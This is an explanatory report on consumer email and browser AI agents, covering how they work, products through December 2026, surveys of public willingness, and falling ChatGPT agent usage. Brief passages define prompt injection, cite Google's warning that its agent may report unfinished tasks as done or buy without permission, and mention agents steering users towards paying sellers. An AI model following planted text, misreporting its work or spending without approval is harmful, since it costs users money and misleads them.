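# Consumer AI agents for email and the web browser: what holds back their use, and how strong the market case is

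## What an email or browser agent is and how it carries out a task

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools, instead of only answering questions. Consumer agents do this for people's personal errands, such as sorting a mailbox, booking a trip, buying a phone charger or cancelling a subscription. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an early one called Operator in January 2025. By December 2026, Google, Meta and the search company Perplexity also offered agents to the public, some of them free.

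An email agent has permission to read a person's mailbox and to draft or send messages from it. A browser agent operates websites as a person does, by reading pages, clicking and typing. Most current products can do both, and some can also make payments, manage a calendar or call a business.

### Chatbots, consumer agents and agents for work

*Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) distinguishes a chatbot, which a user talks to, from an agent, which does things for the user. If someone asks a chatbot for a hotel near a wedding venue, it returns a list, and the person then opens a booking site, types the dates, compares rooms and pays. An agent given the same request can open the booking site itself and get as far as the payment page, or past it.

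The underlying model may be the same in both cases. In the app for Google's Gemini chatbot, the user moves a switch above the text box from Chat to Task and types the request as usual (Simons, 2026, *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*). The switch gives the model tools and permission to use them. A mistake can then result in a real booking or a sent email instead of just a wrong sentence on a screen.

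Agents for companies and programmers use much the same technology as consumer agents, but they differ in who grants access and who bears the loss. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says that ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, launched with controls that let company administrators decide which tools the agent connects to and which actions it can take. A consumer has no administrator, so the same person gives the agent access to the mailbox, approves the purchase and pays for any error. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* states that the user is responsible for whatever Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

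The work and consumer markets overlap. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026 as a paid product for work, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a mass-market product would come "someday", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertised the same agents using the examples of a rising internet bill, a search for a flat and a refund on a television.

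### Two routes: connectors and web pages

A connector is an authorised link that lets an agent use a service such as a mailbox or calendar directly, without its web page. The user signs in to the mail provider once and grants permission. After that, the agent sends the provider short structured requests, such as "find messages from this sender" or "save this draft", and gets data back. Programmers call this kind of channel an API (application programming interface).

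The connector determines what the agent can reach this way. Google's agent can search and summarise Gmail messages, write drafts, reply, forward and apply labels, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. It can also check Google Calendar, answer invitations, and create, move or cancel events. Meta lets people choose whether its agent, Muse, can only read their mail or also send messages for them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). They can also limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

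A connector exists only where somebody has built one, and it offers only the actions its builders included. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, its connectors could read data but not take actions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), ChatGPT could summarise the day's inbox or find a free slot for a meeting, but the user had to take over the agent's browser and log in before it could act on those sites. In October 2026, OpenAI added a link to Apple's iCloud Mail that lets ChatGPT search and read messages, manage drafts and send email, according to a news item alongside MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models*. A mailbox connector still cannot reserve a room at an inn that takes bookings only through its own website.

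For the inn, the agent needs a browser. In OpenAI's Operator, a model called Computer-Using Agent received a screenshot of the page and responded with mouse and keyboard actions, so the website's owner did not have to build anything for it (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). ChatGPT agent added a second, text-only browser, which is more efficient when there is a lot to read. In principle, an agent with a browser can reach any site that a person can open.

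An agent that operates a browser fails more often, and in more ways, than one that uses a connector. OpenAI trained Operator to hand over to the user at login pages, payment forms and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. The company also acknowledged that Operator had trouble with complicated interfaces such as calendars. Google warns that auto browse, the function with which Gemini operates the Chrome browser, may click the wrong button, put the wrong quantity in the cart, forget an item, or report that a task is done when it is not. Some sites also block or restrict agents. Amazon blocks Muse from shopping there, and United Airlines has announced a policy that restricts agents on its platform, according to Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*.

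According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini on Android phones uses a connector to an app if that can do the job, and operates the screen only if it can't. If the app isn't connected yet, the user can choose to connect it. An email task may therefore not involve a browser. In an example from Android Authority, Gemini finds the latest unread message from a colleague, looks in the user's online files for the project the colleague mentioned, and drafts a short reply.

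Since November 2026, Google's agent has also been able to work around a missing connector by making phone calls, at least in most of the United States. Josh Woodward, the vice-president in charge of the Gemini app, asked it to arrange a service for his minivan. As Steele retells it, Gemini called two nearby dealerships, disclosed that it was an AI, and found an appointment that fitted his Google Calendar.

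### The working loop

Whichever route it takes, an agent works in a loop. It reads the current state, chooses one step, carries it out, and reads again to see what happened.

Suppose the page is a flight search and the user has to arrive on Friday 11 June. The agent takes a screenshot, finds the date field and clicks on it. The next screenshot shows a small calendar open at December. The agent clicks the arrow until June appears, picks the 11th and checks that the field now shows 11 June. If it shows 11 July, the agent has to notice and go back. OpenAI wrote that Operator could correct itself in this way, and that it handed control to the user when it got stuck. An error the agent misses is more troublesome because every later step builds on it. In this example, the agent would go on to compare fares for July instead of June.

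An email agent follows the same loop. It reads the messages that a search returns, decides whether they answer the question, and either searches again or starts a draft.

The user steps in at set points in this loop. In Chrome, the user describes the task and Gemini shows a plan. The user checks that the plan reflects the request and the right personal details, then clicks to start. While the agent works, a notification appears whenever it needs something from the user. At an approval step, the agent asks the user to confirm an action before performing it. In a take-over, the user does the step by hand and then gives back control.

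In auto browse, Google requires the user to take over to accept terms of service, create an account or complete the final step of a financial transaction. The user only has to approve sending a message, submitting a web form, scheduling an event or changing their data. However, Google's help page for the wider agent lists purchases among the actions that Gemini carries out after the user confirms them, so a user may not know in advance whether they will have to complete a purchase themselves or only approve it.

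An agent that asked about every action would be simple to build, but Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start to approve by reflex, so the approvals no longer protect anyone. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones if the user has authorised them before. A second program, Sentinel, runs alongside Muse and decides whether to allow each proposed action, block it, or refer it to the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a similar safeguard for Dots, a separate check before the agent acts.

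These are the sellers' own accounts of how their products should behave. Google says its agent might mistakenly buy something without the user's permission, so a request for approval is very likely but not guaranteed.

### Where the agent runs, and what that does to logins

When a person signs in to a website, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser and uses it to recognise them next time. An agent therefore has access to any account that is signed in on the browser it uses. That browser can run on the user's own computer or on one in a company's data centre.

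Google's agent can use either the user's own Chrome or a cloud browser, according to its help page. In the user's Chrome, the agent can use every site where the user is already signed in, but the computer has to stay awake with Chrome running. In the cloud browser, the task continues after the user shuts the laptop, but if a site asks for a sign-in, the task stops until the user takes over. Google keeps the cookies from cloud sessions, so later visits tend to go more smoothly, although it may delete them to protect the user's privacy.

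The agent can also switch between the user's own browser and a cloud browser in the middle of a task. If the user closes the laptop, Gemini may carry on in the cloud browser, where the user may never have signed in. The task could then stall at a login page until the user checks their phone.

Other agents are set up differently. Operator and ChatGPT agent ran on OpenAI's computers. Muse runs on a separate machine in Meta's cloud for each user. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas were full browsers that people installed on their own devices. OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose code anyone can use and change, runs on the user's own hardware or on a cheap rented server.

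Passwords need separate treatment because few people want to type one into a chat. In 2025, OpenAI had users take over the agent's browser to type their passwords, and it collected nothing during that time. Google's password manager can sign in for the agent, with the user's permission, without showing the password to Gemini. Meta keeps credentials in a store that lets Muse use them without seeing them.

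All of these keep the password from the model, but none limits what the agent can do once it is inside the account. The main difference between the two locations is which accounts the agent can reach. An agent in the user's own browser may have access to the user's mail, bank and shopping accounts from the start. This makes prompt injection more dangerous, where an agent reads text planted in a page or message and wrongly follows it as an instruction. Google says that it restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. An agent in the cloud starts with no open accounts and interrupts the user more, but as it accumulates saved sign-ins over months, its access becomes more like that of an agent in the user's browser.

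### One errand from start to finish

In this invented example, a user in Chicago asks an agent to "book a flight and hotel for a wedding and email the hosts my arrival time". The wedding is in Savannah, Georgia, on a Saturday afternoon in June, and the invitation came by email. The points where the agent stops are based on the companies' published rules.

The agent has to start in the mailbox because the request leaves out the date and the place. This requires the first login, to the mail account, which the user normally provides once for all tasks. A search finds the invitation and the hosts' address. It may also find an older message that names a different venue, and the agent must then work out which venue is current. The calendar shows a meeting until three o'clock on Friday, so the flight has to leave after that.

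Next, the agent needs to know the user's preferences. It may not be able to tell from the mailbox whether the user would rather save eighty dollars or avoid a change of planes, wants to check a bag, or plans to stay where the other guests are staying. It can ask, use preferences it has on file, or guess. Operator let people save their preferred airlines for Booking.com, and Muse stores details that a person has mentioned only once. Guessing is quickest, but it can leave the user with a flight they wouldn't have chosen, such as one with a tight connection.

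The agent now shows its plan, and the user gives a first approval. Searching for flights and rooms usually needs no login, so the loop can run for a while without help. Because the flight and the room depend on each other, the agent should make sure a room is free before it buys a nonrefundable ticket.

At the airline's site, the agent may need a second login, for the user's frequent-flyer account. The user may already be logged in if the agent is working in their own browser, but in a cloud browser the agent stops and waits for the user to log in. It then fills in the passenger's name and date of birth, which it must get from the user or another source, and reaches the payment page.

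The products differ most at this point. Operator would have asked the user to enter the card details. Auto browse leaves the final click to the user. Muse asks for approval and can then pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link produces a single-use card number, so the shop never receives the real one. Tasks in Gemini, the newest version of Google's agent, lets the user set a budget and needs approval before it shares payment information. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that Tasks sometimes still leaves the final click to the user. With United, the agent might not reach a payment page, and the user would have to book that flight by hand or accept another carrier.

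The hotel means a second payment, a second approval and perhaps a third login.

A careless agent can also make mistakes in the email to the hosts. It should take the arrival time from the airline's confirmation message, not the search page, because the flight it booked may differ from the one it selected. Finding the confirmation also shows that the booking exists, which guards against the false report of success that Google warns about. Savannah is an hour ahead of Chicago, so an agent that only adds the length of the flight to the departure time will give the hosts the wrong arrival time. After the user gives final approval, the agent sends the email through the mail connector. If the user has let Muse read mail but not send it, the user has to send the message.

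Not counting the original mailbox permission, the user has stepped in at least six times: to state preferences, approve the plan, sign in to the airline, deal with two payments and approve the email. Each interruption is short, but the user has to be reachable for all of them, and a fare can change while the agent waits.

### The main products by date

Companies have been quick to rename these products or change their plans for them. Three of the first four on this list are gone or being phased out.

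- January 2025: Operator, from OpenAI, a browser agent in the cloud. OpenAI folded it into ChatGPT agent six months later.
- July 2025: Comet, from Perplexity, a web browser with an assistant that can send emails and buy products. At first only subscribers to Perplexity's most expensive plan could use it, and since October 2025 it has been free to download.
- July 2025: ChatGPT agent, which joined Operator's browser to connectors that could read a mailbox. It treated sending email as a critical task that the user had to watch. OpenAI removed it in August 2026.
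- October 2025: ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's own browser, at first for Mac computers only. OpenAI began to close it in July 2026.
- Early 2026: OpenClaw, the work of the programmer Peter Steinberger, who joined OpenAI that February. It connects to email, calendars and messaging apps. One user whom MK interviewed, an IT consultant in Bengaluru, has it read his Gmail and summarise the previous day's important messages.
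- May 2026: Gemini Spark, from Google, which runs in the cloud and takes tasks at a Gmail address of its own, so that a user can write to it as to a colleague, according to The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026).
- July 2026: ChatGPT Work, which reaches Gmail, Outlook and, since October, iCloud Mail through connectors that OpenAI calls plugins. On a desktop computer it also has a built-in browser and can operate other programs.
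- 8 September 2026: Muse, from Meta, so far in the United States only. It reads mail or also sends it, as the user decides, and asks before each message goes out.
- 29 September 2026: Dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presents as agents that are always on. Each has its own computer and works across the apps that the user connects. In a short test by the journalist Casey Newton, which Newsroom America summarised, one drafted an email to a lawyer and turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his diary.
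- 17 November 2026: Tasks in Gemini, free in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India, as Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*, announced.

The last of these is Gemini Spark under a new name. Steele dates the change to October 2026, and Simons also says Tasks began as Spark. The product has grown since the renaming. In the United States, Gemini can now act on emails that users forward to it, as well as make phone calls and card payments. Google listed Spark's Gmail functions as searching, summarising, drafting, replying, forwarding and labelling, with a confirmation before anything is sent.

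On 3 December 2026, Simons reported that Google had extended Tasks to 184 more markets. The expansion excluded Europe, apparently because of its privacy rules, though Woodward said Google hoped to launch there next. The day before, OpenAI had brought Dots to paying subscribers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland.

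## What surveys show about awareness, use and willingness

In October 2026, Channel V Media, a public relations agency in New York, published a survey in which 8% of American adults said they use AI agents. Four weeks later SEON, which sells fraud prevention, published one in which 68% said they use an agent at least once a week for a personal task. The first figure, if right, would make agents a niche product, while the second would mean that most Americans already use agents every week and sellers only need to persuade them to pay.

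Most of the year's surveys took place before September, when Meta released Muse, and before Google made Tasks in Gemini free, so they can't show how either product affected awareness or use.

### Chatbots as the baseline

The best point of comparison is a survey about chatbots by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in the United States. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 87% of American adults had heard at least a little about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, 49% ever use one, and 24% use one daily. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, mostly online and some by telephone, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points.

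Out of every 100 adults, 24 use chatbots every day, 25 use them less often, 38 have heard of them but don't use them, and 13 have heard nothing about them or gave no answer. The awareness-use gap is the share of people who have heard of a product minus the share who use it. For chatbots, it is 38 percentage points.

In the summer of 2024, roughly seven in ten Americans had heard of chatbots and 33% had used one, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). By 2026 both figures had risen by about the same amount, so the gap between them had barely changed. But among people who knew of chatbots, the share who had used one rose from a little under half to 56%. The comparison is approximate because Pew reworded its question about use between the two surveys.

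### From hearing about agents to letting them act

In March 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked about agents in a survey of 2,021 American adults. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) explains that Ipsos recruits its panel from a random sample of addresses, which reduces the risk that people join because they have a special interest in technology.

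Half of the adults had used an AI service in the past week. Ipsos (2026) asked those 1,032 people how they had ever interacted with one. The most common answer was typing a question (75%), followed by having the AI search the web (48%). Fewer had used AI inside another app, such as Gemini in Gmail (27%), or talked to it aloud (15%). The least common of the seven answers, at 9%, was "Used an AI system that autonomously completed tasks (e.g., autonomous AI agent)".

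Nine per cent of half the population is between 4% and 5% of all adults. That could be too low, because Ipsos asked only people who had used AI that week, and some of the others may have tried an agent earlier. It could also be too high as a measure of consumer agent use, because programmers who use coding agents at work could truthfully give the same answer.

Channel V Media's 8% comes from a survey in June, three months later. The research company Prosper Insights & Analytics surveyed 7,675 adults for the agency, which describes the sample as nationally representative. Rijo (2026) notes in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* that the agency gave 7% in its email to journalists and 8% in its release, and did not reconcile the two. The share of people using agents in June should not be higher than the share who had ever used one by March, unless many people started in between.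 Some probably did, but differences in wording and sampling could produce a gap of three or four points without any growth.

The accounting and consulting firm EY found more use in a survey of several countries. In its 2026 AI Sentiment Report, 84% of respondents had used AI in the past six months, 16% had used AI systems that act without human intervention, and nearly one in ten had bought something through an agent, according to AI Magazine (2026). Even in this survey, only about one in five AI users had used a system that acts by itself.

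Pew asked about awareness of chatbots and Ipsos about use of agents, so estimating the gap between awareness and use of agents requires combining surveys and assuming how many people have heard of agents. That share is unlikely to exceed the 87% who have heard of chatbots. A cautious lower figure is the 44% who told Pew they had heard a lot about chatbots. If 5% of adults have used an agent, the gap is then between 39 and 82 percentage points. Using Channel V Media's figure of 8%, it is between 36 and 79 points.

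That range is too wide to be of much use, but even with the lower figure for awareness and the higher one for use, fewer than one in five people who have heard of agents use one. By comparison, more than half of people who have heard of chatbots use them.

The National Research Group, a market research company, found that most AI users don't really know what the technology could do for them beyond basic search, according to MediaPost's *Growth Of Sophisticated AI Use By Consumers Lags* (2026).

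The last step is to let an agent act without approval. *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* (Hale, 2026) reports research by Accenture, another consulting firm, in which one consumer in ten would let an agent complete transactions this way. In the same research, 74% said they trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend, but most of them would not let it pay unsupervised.

| Step | Chatbots, United States | Agents |
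|---|---|---|
| Have heard of them | 87% | 44% to 87%, by assumption |
| Have used them | 49% | 4% to 5% of American adults in March |
| Use them now or regularly | 24% daily | 8% of American adults in June |
| Would let them complete a purchase without approval | – | about 10% in Accenture's research |

The figures for agents come from different samples, so the table can't show how many people drop out from one row to the next. But the fall after the first row is too large for sampling differences to explain.

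### Why one survey found 8% and another 68%

An agent is one kind of AI service, so the share of people who use an agent every week can't be larger than the share who use any AI every week. Ipsos put that share at 50% in March. It has grown since then, but not obviously by enough to reach SEON's 68%. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 68% of Americans use AI of any kind for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024. For SEON's figure to describe agents in the strict sense, every one of those people would have to use an agent weekly.

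SEON's respondents much more likely counted ordinary chatbots as AI agents. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) does not define an AI agent in its account of the survey. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week could reasonably answer that they use an AI agent weekly for a personal task.

Channel V Media didn't disclose its definition either, so an undefined term alone can't explain why its figure is so much lower. The difference may come from the other questions. Channel V Media also measured the use of generative AI, which writes text and makes images, and found that between 32% and 47% of each generation used it. Someone who has already reported using ChatGPT as generative AI has less reason to report it again as an agent. Ipsos's respondents had a similar choice, because typing a question and using an agent were separate items on one list.

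People often have trouble saying which AI product they use, or whether they use one at all. Ipsos asked people who had used Gemini how they reached it and let them choose more than one answer. 47% said they had seen an AI summary at the top of an ordinary Google search, and 39% had typed a question into Gemini itself. When Pew asked what technology first comes to mind when people think of AI, about three in ten named chatbots, by far the most common answer.

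EMARKETER's *One-third of US adults use AI agents for discovery* has the same problem as SEON's result. It reports that 33% of American adults were regularly or frequently using personal AI agents to discover or interact with brands in July 2025. ChatGPT agent and Comet came out only that month, so a third of adults can't have been using products of that kind.

The choice of respondents matters too, though less. *AI in Everyday Life* (2026), by the survey software company QuestionPro, surveyed 1,000 American adults in August 2026 from panels that people choose to join. Only 23.6% said they never intentionally use AI tools, so about 76% do. Six months earlier, Pew found that 49% used chatbots. Part of the difference may be growth, but people who join online panels are probably also more comfortable with software than the rest of the public. SEON surveyed people online and weighted the results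 on nine demographic variables. This corrects for having too many young people, for example, but not for having too many young people who like technology.

Still, oversampling AI users can't explain the 68% figure. Ipsos found that only 9% of weekly AI users had ever used an agent, so even a sample of only AI users should give a figure near 9%.

Careless answers distort small figures more than large ones, so Channel V Media's 8% could be somewhat too high. If three respondents in a hundred tick the box for agents without reading it, they make up more than a third of an 8% result but hardly affect a 68% result. To catch such answers, the October edition of Epoch AI's poll included an AI service that doesn't exist, and Ipsos removed everyone who claimed to use it. The poll also defined "AI service" for respondents at the start.

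Both sponsors have a commercial interest in the results. SEON sells a product that helps businesses tell honest agents from fraudulent ones, so it benefits if people use agents every week and worry about their credit cards. Channel V Media advises brands on how AI systems describe them, and it emphasized the 40% of people who would let an agent do at least one task. Neither interest makes the data wrong, and 8% is a modest figure for a company that wants clients to prepare for agents.

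The best estimate for mid-2026 is therefore a single-digit share. SEON's 68% is better read as a measure of personal AI use in general. The SEON survey's questions about money are more useful because they described a specific act and so needed less interpretation.

### Which tasks people would hand over

The Australian research firm Conjointly surveyed 1,442 Australian adults in October 2026 and found that 26% would consider using a personal AI agent, 51% would not and 23% were unsure (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*). It also asked which of ten everyday tasks they would let an agent do without checking first, and half would allow none. Americans were a little more willing. Of the 1,385 who were asked the same questions, 32% would consider an agent and 40% would allow none of the tasks unchecked.

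Among Australians, adding items to a shopping list ranked highest at 25%, and making a purchase was near the bottom at 7%. American surveys covered some of the same tasks and several others. In June 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,126 adult citizens what they would definitely or probably let AI do without human oversight. QuestionPro and Channel V Media each used their own list of tasks.

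| Task | Australians, Conjointly | Americans | American survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer calls and messages | – | 28% | YouGov |
| Add items to a shopping list | 25% | – | – |
| Manage a calendar | 17% | 25% | QuestionPro |
| Schedule appointments | – | 25% | QuestionPro |
| Negotiate a bill or the price of a major purchase | 19% | 28% | YouGov |
| Pay bills | – | 19% | QuestionPro |
| Reserve a table at a restaurant | 17% | 12% | Channel V Media, from Rijo |
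| Buy groceries | – | 11% | Channel V Media, from Rijo |
| Book flights or holidays | 8% | – | – |
| Make a purchase | 7% | – | – |
| Buy a car | – | 5% | Channel V Media, from Rijo |

Comparisons within one survey are safer than comparisons between surveys. Across separate surveys, more Australians than Americans seem willing to let an agent reserve a table, but Americans were more willing when Conjointly asked both. The lower American figure probably reflects a different question. Within each survey, willingness falls as the task involves more money or becomes harder to undo. QuestionPro's respondents were more willing to let an agent handle their calendar than their bills, and 61% ruled out bills altogether. Channel V Media's respondents were more than twice as likely to let an agent book a restaurant as buy a car.

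Negotiation is an exception, since it involves money yet came second on Conjointly's list and tied for first among the tasks in YouGov's poll. Perhaps people picture an agent that can only save them money, because they would still decide whether to buy. Neither result shows whether they would let the agent accept the deal.

Willingness to let AI send email is harder to judge because YouGov's question combined it with phone calls. In that survey, 28% would let AI "handle" their calls and messages and reply for them, which is high for something so personal, though the figure includes people who answered "probably". Having AI write an email is already fairly common. In QuestionPro's survey, 18% had done so in the previous month, and they presumably read the email before sending it. For these people, using an agent that drafts emails and waits for approval would be little different from what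 they already do.

Access to the mailbox may be the greater obstacle. When SEON asked what information people would share with an agent, the most common answer was location (38%), followed by purchase history and calendar access (34% each). Only 15% would share financial information, and 32% would share nothing. A mailbox contains most of this information, including receipts, appointments, travel plans and messages from the bank. Someone willing to share their calendar but not their bank balance can't easily give an agent access to only the appointments in their inbox.

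The share of people who object to an agent making payments depends heavily on how much the agent decides. In SEON's survey, 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card for a purchase they had requested. Riskified, another seller of fraud prevention, found 55% uncomfortable with agents making purchases on their behalf, according to Chain Store Age. *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, from the research firm Forrester, reports that three-quarters of online adults surveyed in the United States, Britain and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent that completes a purchase and pays autonomously.

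Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026) found that between 56% and 74% of Americans were at least somewhat uncomfortable with each of five possible uses of agents. Those figures are no lower than the results from fraud-prevention companies, which may have an interest in finding fear because they sell security. Consumer Reports is a non-profit organisation that tests products and does not sell fraud prevention. It defined its terms for respondents before asking about AI in banking, lending and insurance.

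People are more willing to use AI for shopping if they make the payment themselves. Search Engine Land found that 78% of consumers had used AI to shop in the past six months, mostly to research products and find the best price. *Consumers Want AI to Shop With Them, Not for Them* (May 2026), from the payments trade publisher PYMNTS, similarly found that people welcomed help with finding and comparing products but wanted a human to oversee payments and irreversible decisions.

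### How a list of tasks produces a large headline

Channel V Media's 40% counts everyone who chose at least one task, but no more than about 12% chose any single task. This kind of total grows as the list of tasks gets longer, even if people are no more interested in any of them.

Channel V Media's 40% can't be compared with the 60% of Americans who would allow at least one of Conjointly's ten tasks, because Channel V Media did not say how many tasks it offered. The share who would allow at least one task also depends on how much people's choices overlap. Suppose 12% of people would hand over each of ten tasks. The share who would hand over at least one is 12% if the same people choose every task, and 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%, if each choice is independent of the others. It can fall anywhere between the two without any change in how popular each task is.

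PYMNTS has published totals that are further apart than these. *Everyday Planning and Shopping Lead Consumer Shift to AI Assistants* reports that roughly 30% of 2,113 American adults surveyed in October 2025 would let an AI assistant independently manage certain personal tasks, such as organising schedules or helping with shopping decisions. A few months later, PYMNTS published a survey of 2,299 adults, covering 54 personal uses, under the headline *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* (2026). Public opinion is unlikely to have moved 40 points in that time. The second article also reports that consumers drew firm boundaries around financial trust.

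For a company deciding what to build, the figure for one task is more useful than either total, because someone who would let an agent run the thermostat may not want one that books flights.

### Why people refuse

Pew asked people who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons. Six in ten called lack of interest a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. Fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use a chatbot as a major reason, and fewer than one in five cited fear of being judged. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start using chatbots within a year.

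Surveys about agents have focused on risk. In SEON's survey, 43% of respondents were not confident that they could tell whether an agent's request for information or account access was legitimate, and 39% did not trust agents to recognise a suspicious situation. Asked for their main concern, 20% chose a scammer gaining access to the agent or their accounts, and another 20% chose the agent sharing their information without permission. More than half of Riskified's respondents believed AI could increase online fraud.

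In QuestionPro's survey about AI in general, the most common concern was privacy (46%), followed by incorrect information (44%), data security (38%) and scams (33%). Accuracy could matter more when people decide whether to use an agent, because an error in a booking is harder to accept than an error in an answer.

Shoppers in a study by the advertising company Horizon Media were also sceptical that agents act in their best interest, according to MediaPost's *Horizon* (2026). This concern is separate from fraud, because even a perfectly secure agent could steer its user towards a seller who pays for the recommendation.

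Among SEON's respondents who had an opinion, 65% said the company behind an AI agent should take responsibility if the agent completes a fraudulent transaction. Another 14% said they should bear it themselves, 11% chose the merchant and 10% the bank or card provider. When Riskified asked about unauthorised or mistaken purchases, half chose the AI platform. Google's rule makes the user responsible, which is contrary to what most people in both surveys want.

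SEON also asked what would increase trust. Half of respondents chose human support if something went wrong, 42% the ability to reverse mistakes and 39% strong identity verification. The first two help after an error has happened, and a more capable model would not provide them. Another 23% said nothing would increase their trust.

These surveys don't establish that fear is the main reason people don't use agents. SEON and Riskified sell fraud protection, so they naturally asked about fraud. When Pew offered lack of interest as an answer, respondents chose it more often than any other reason. If the same is true of agents, better security would win over people who are worried, but a large group would still see no task worth delegating. The 51% of Australians who would not consider an agent may include many of them.

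### Age and experience

Older people are less likely to have heard of chatbots, but that accounts for only part of the age difference in use. In Pew's survey, the gap between the share of people who have heard of chatbots and the share who use them is also wider after age 50.

| Age | Have heard of chatbots | Use them | Gap in points | Use them daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 95% | 66% | 29 | 31% |
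| 30–49 | 93% | 61% | 32 | 34% |
| 50–64 | 89% | 42% | 47 | 19% |
| 65 and over | 70% | 23% | 47 | 7% |

Willingness to use agents also falls with age. Among Australians under 30, 38% would consider a personal agent, compared with 34% of those aged 30 to 55 and 12% of those over 55. In the oldest group, 65% would not trust an agent with any of Conjointly's ten tasks.

In SEON's survey, 34% of Millennials, who are now roughly 30 to 45, were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, compared with 47% of the younger Gen Z, 52% of Gen X and 65% of Boomers. Millennials may have more errands and more money to spend on them, though SEON's figures don't test that explanation. Women were more often uncomfortable than men, by 56% to 43%.

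Experience with AI makes an even larger difference than age. In YouGov's June poll, 52% of people who use AI at least daily would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of people who never use it. PYMNTS found in 2025 that 44% of people who don't use conversational AI would not let an autonomous agent do any of the tasks in its survey. *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, 2026) reports that in more recent PYMNTS data, experience with AI and pressure on a person's life predict who is ready to hand over control first.

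More people may accept agents as they get used to chatbots, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether using chatbots makes people more willing, because people who trust software also take it up sooner. Age complicates the comparison further, because older adults use chatbots least. To find out whether experience itself changes minds, a researcher would have to ask the same people before and after they started using AI.

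### What stated willingness can predict

Channel V Media found five people willing to hand over a task to an agent for every person who uses one. People can say yes to a hypothetical agent without connecting a mailbox, checking a plan or waiting at a login page. Some of the willing people who don't use an agent may never have found a product that does what they want, and others will lose interest when they find one. The survey doesn't measure how many belong to each group.

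When people say in a survey that they won't use a technology, their answer is not a very reliable guide to what they will do either, because someone who distrusts a technology may use it anyway if it saves enough trouble. About seven in ten Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure, as Gottfried and colleagues found, yet use of chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in under two years. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

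Many of the refusals also concern agents that act without approval, which companies mostly don't offer. Conjointly asked about agents that act without checking first, and a British YouGov survey from December 2025 found that 72% would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. But Muse asks before it sends a message, and Google's auto browse leaves the final click of a purchase to the user. A person could reject everything on Conjointly's list and still be content with an agent like these. The 26% of Australians and 32% of Americans who would consider a personal agent at all are a better guide to possible interest, though many of them may never use one.

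The ranking of tasks by people's willingness to delegate them is probably more reliable than the percentage reported for any one task. Most surveys, despite different sponsors, samples and wording, show that people are more willing to delegate lists and calendars than travel and payments. This favours email and calendar agents to reach a broad public first, and browser agents that stop at the payment page over those that go past it. It also creates a commercial problem, because the tasks people are most willing to delegate involve no spending.

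## What usage records show about take-up and staying power

Survey answers depend on what people think an agent is. Usage records avoid that problem because they count what people did with one named product, but companies choose which numbers to publish and when. One of the most useful records, which OpenAI did not announce, shows how use of ChatGPT agent, the browser agent it added to ChatGPT in July 2025, rose and then fell.

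### Four million users, then fewer than one million

ChatGPT agent peaked around its launch, when four million paying ChatGPT users used it each week. A few months later, the number had dropped below one million. Both figures come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the product, whom The Information, a technology news site, cited in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*

At its peak, the agent had four million users, about 11% of the 35 million people who paid for ChatGPT and used it at least once a week. That is a lot of people for a new feature, but only 0.6% of the 680 million who used ChatGPT each week, most of them without paying.

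OpenAI wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent, according to The Information. That would be 68 million of 680 million users, or 17 times the agent's peak. It is also nearly twice the number of paying users, so OpenAI would have had to open the agent to people who don't pay. If the goal referred only to paying users, the agent met it at launch, but the share using it then fell to less than 3%.

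Infrequent use could explain the fall even if people liked the agent, because few people book a trip or cancel a subscription every week. If all four million had used ChatGPT agent once a month from then on, a little under one million would have used it in an average week, which would match the reported figure. However, the reasons that came out of OpenAI suggest a less favorable explanation.

The main problem was that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. The Information connects this to a wider problem with ChatGPT. Many users don't realise that it can suggest how to revive a dying plant from a photograph, or explain a computer error from a screenshot.

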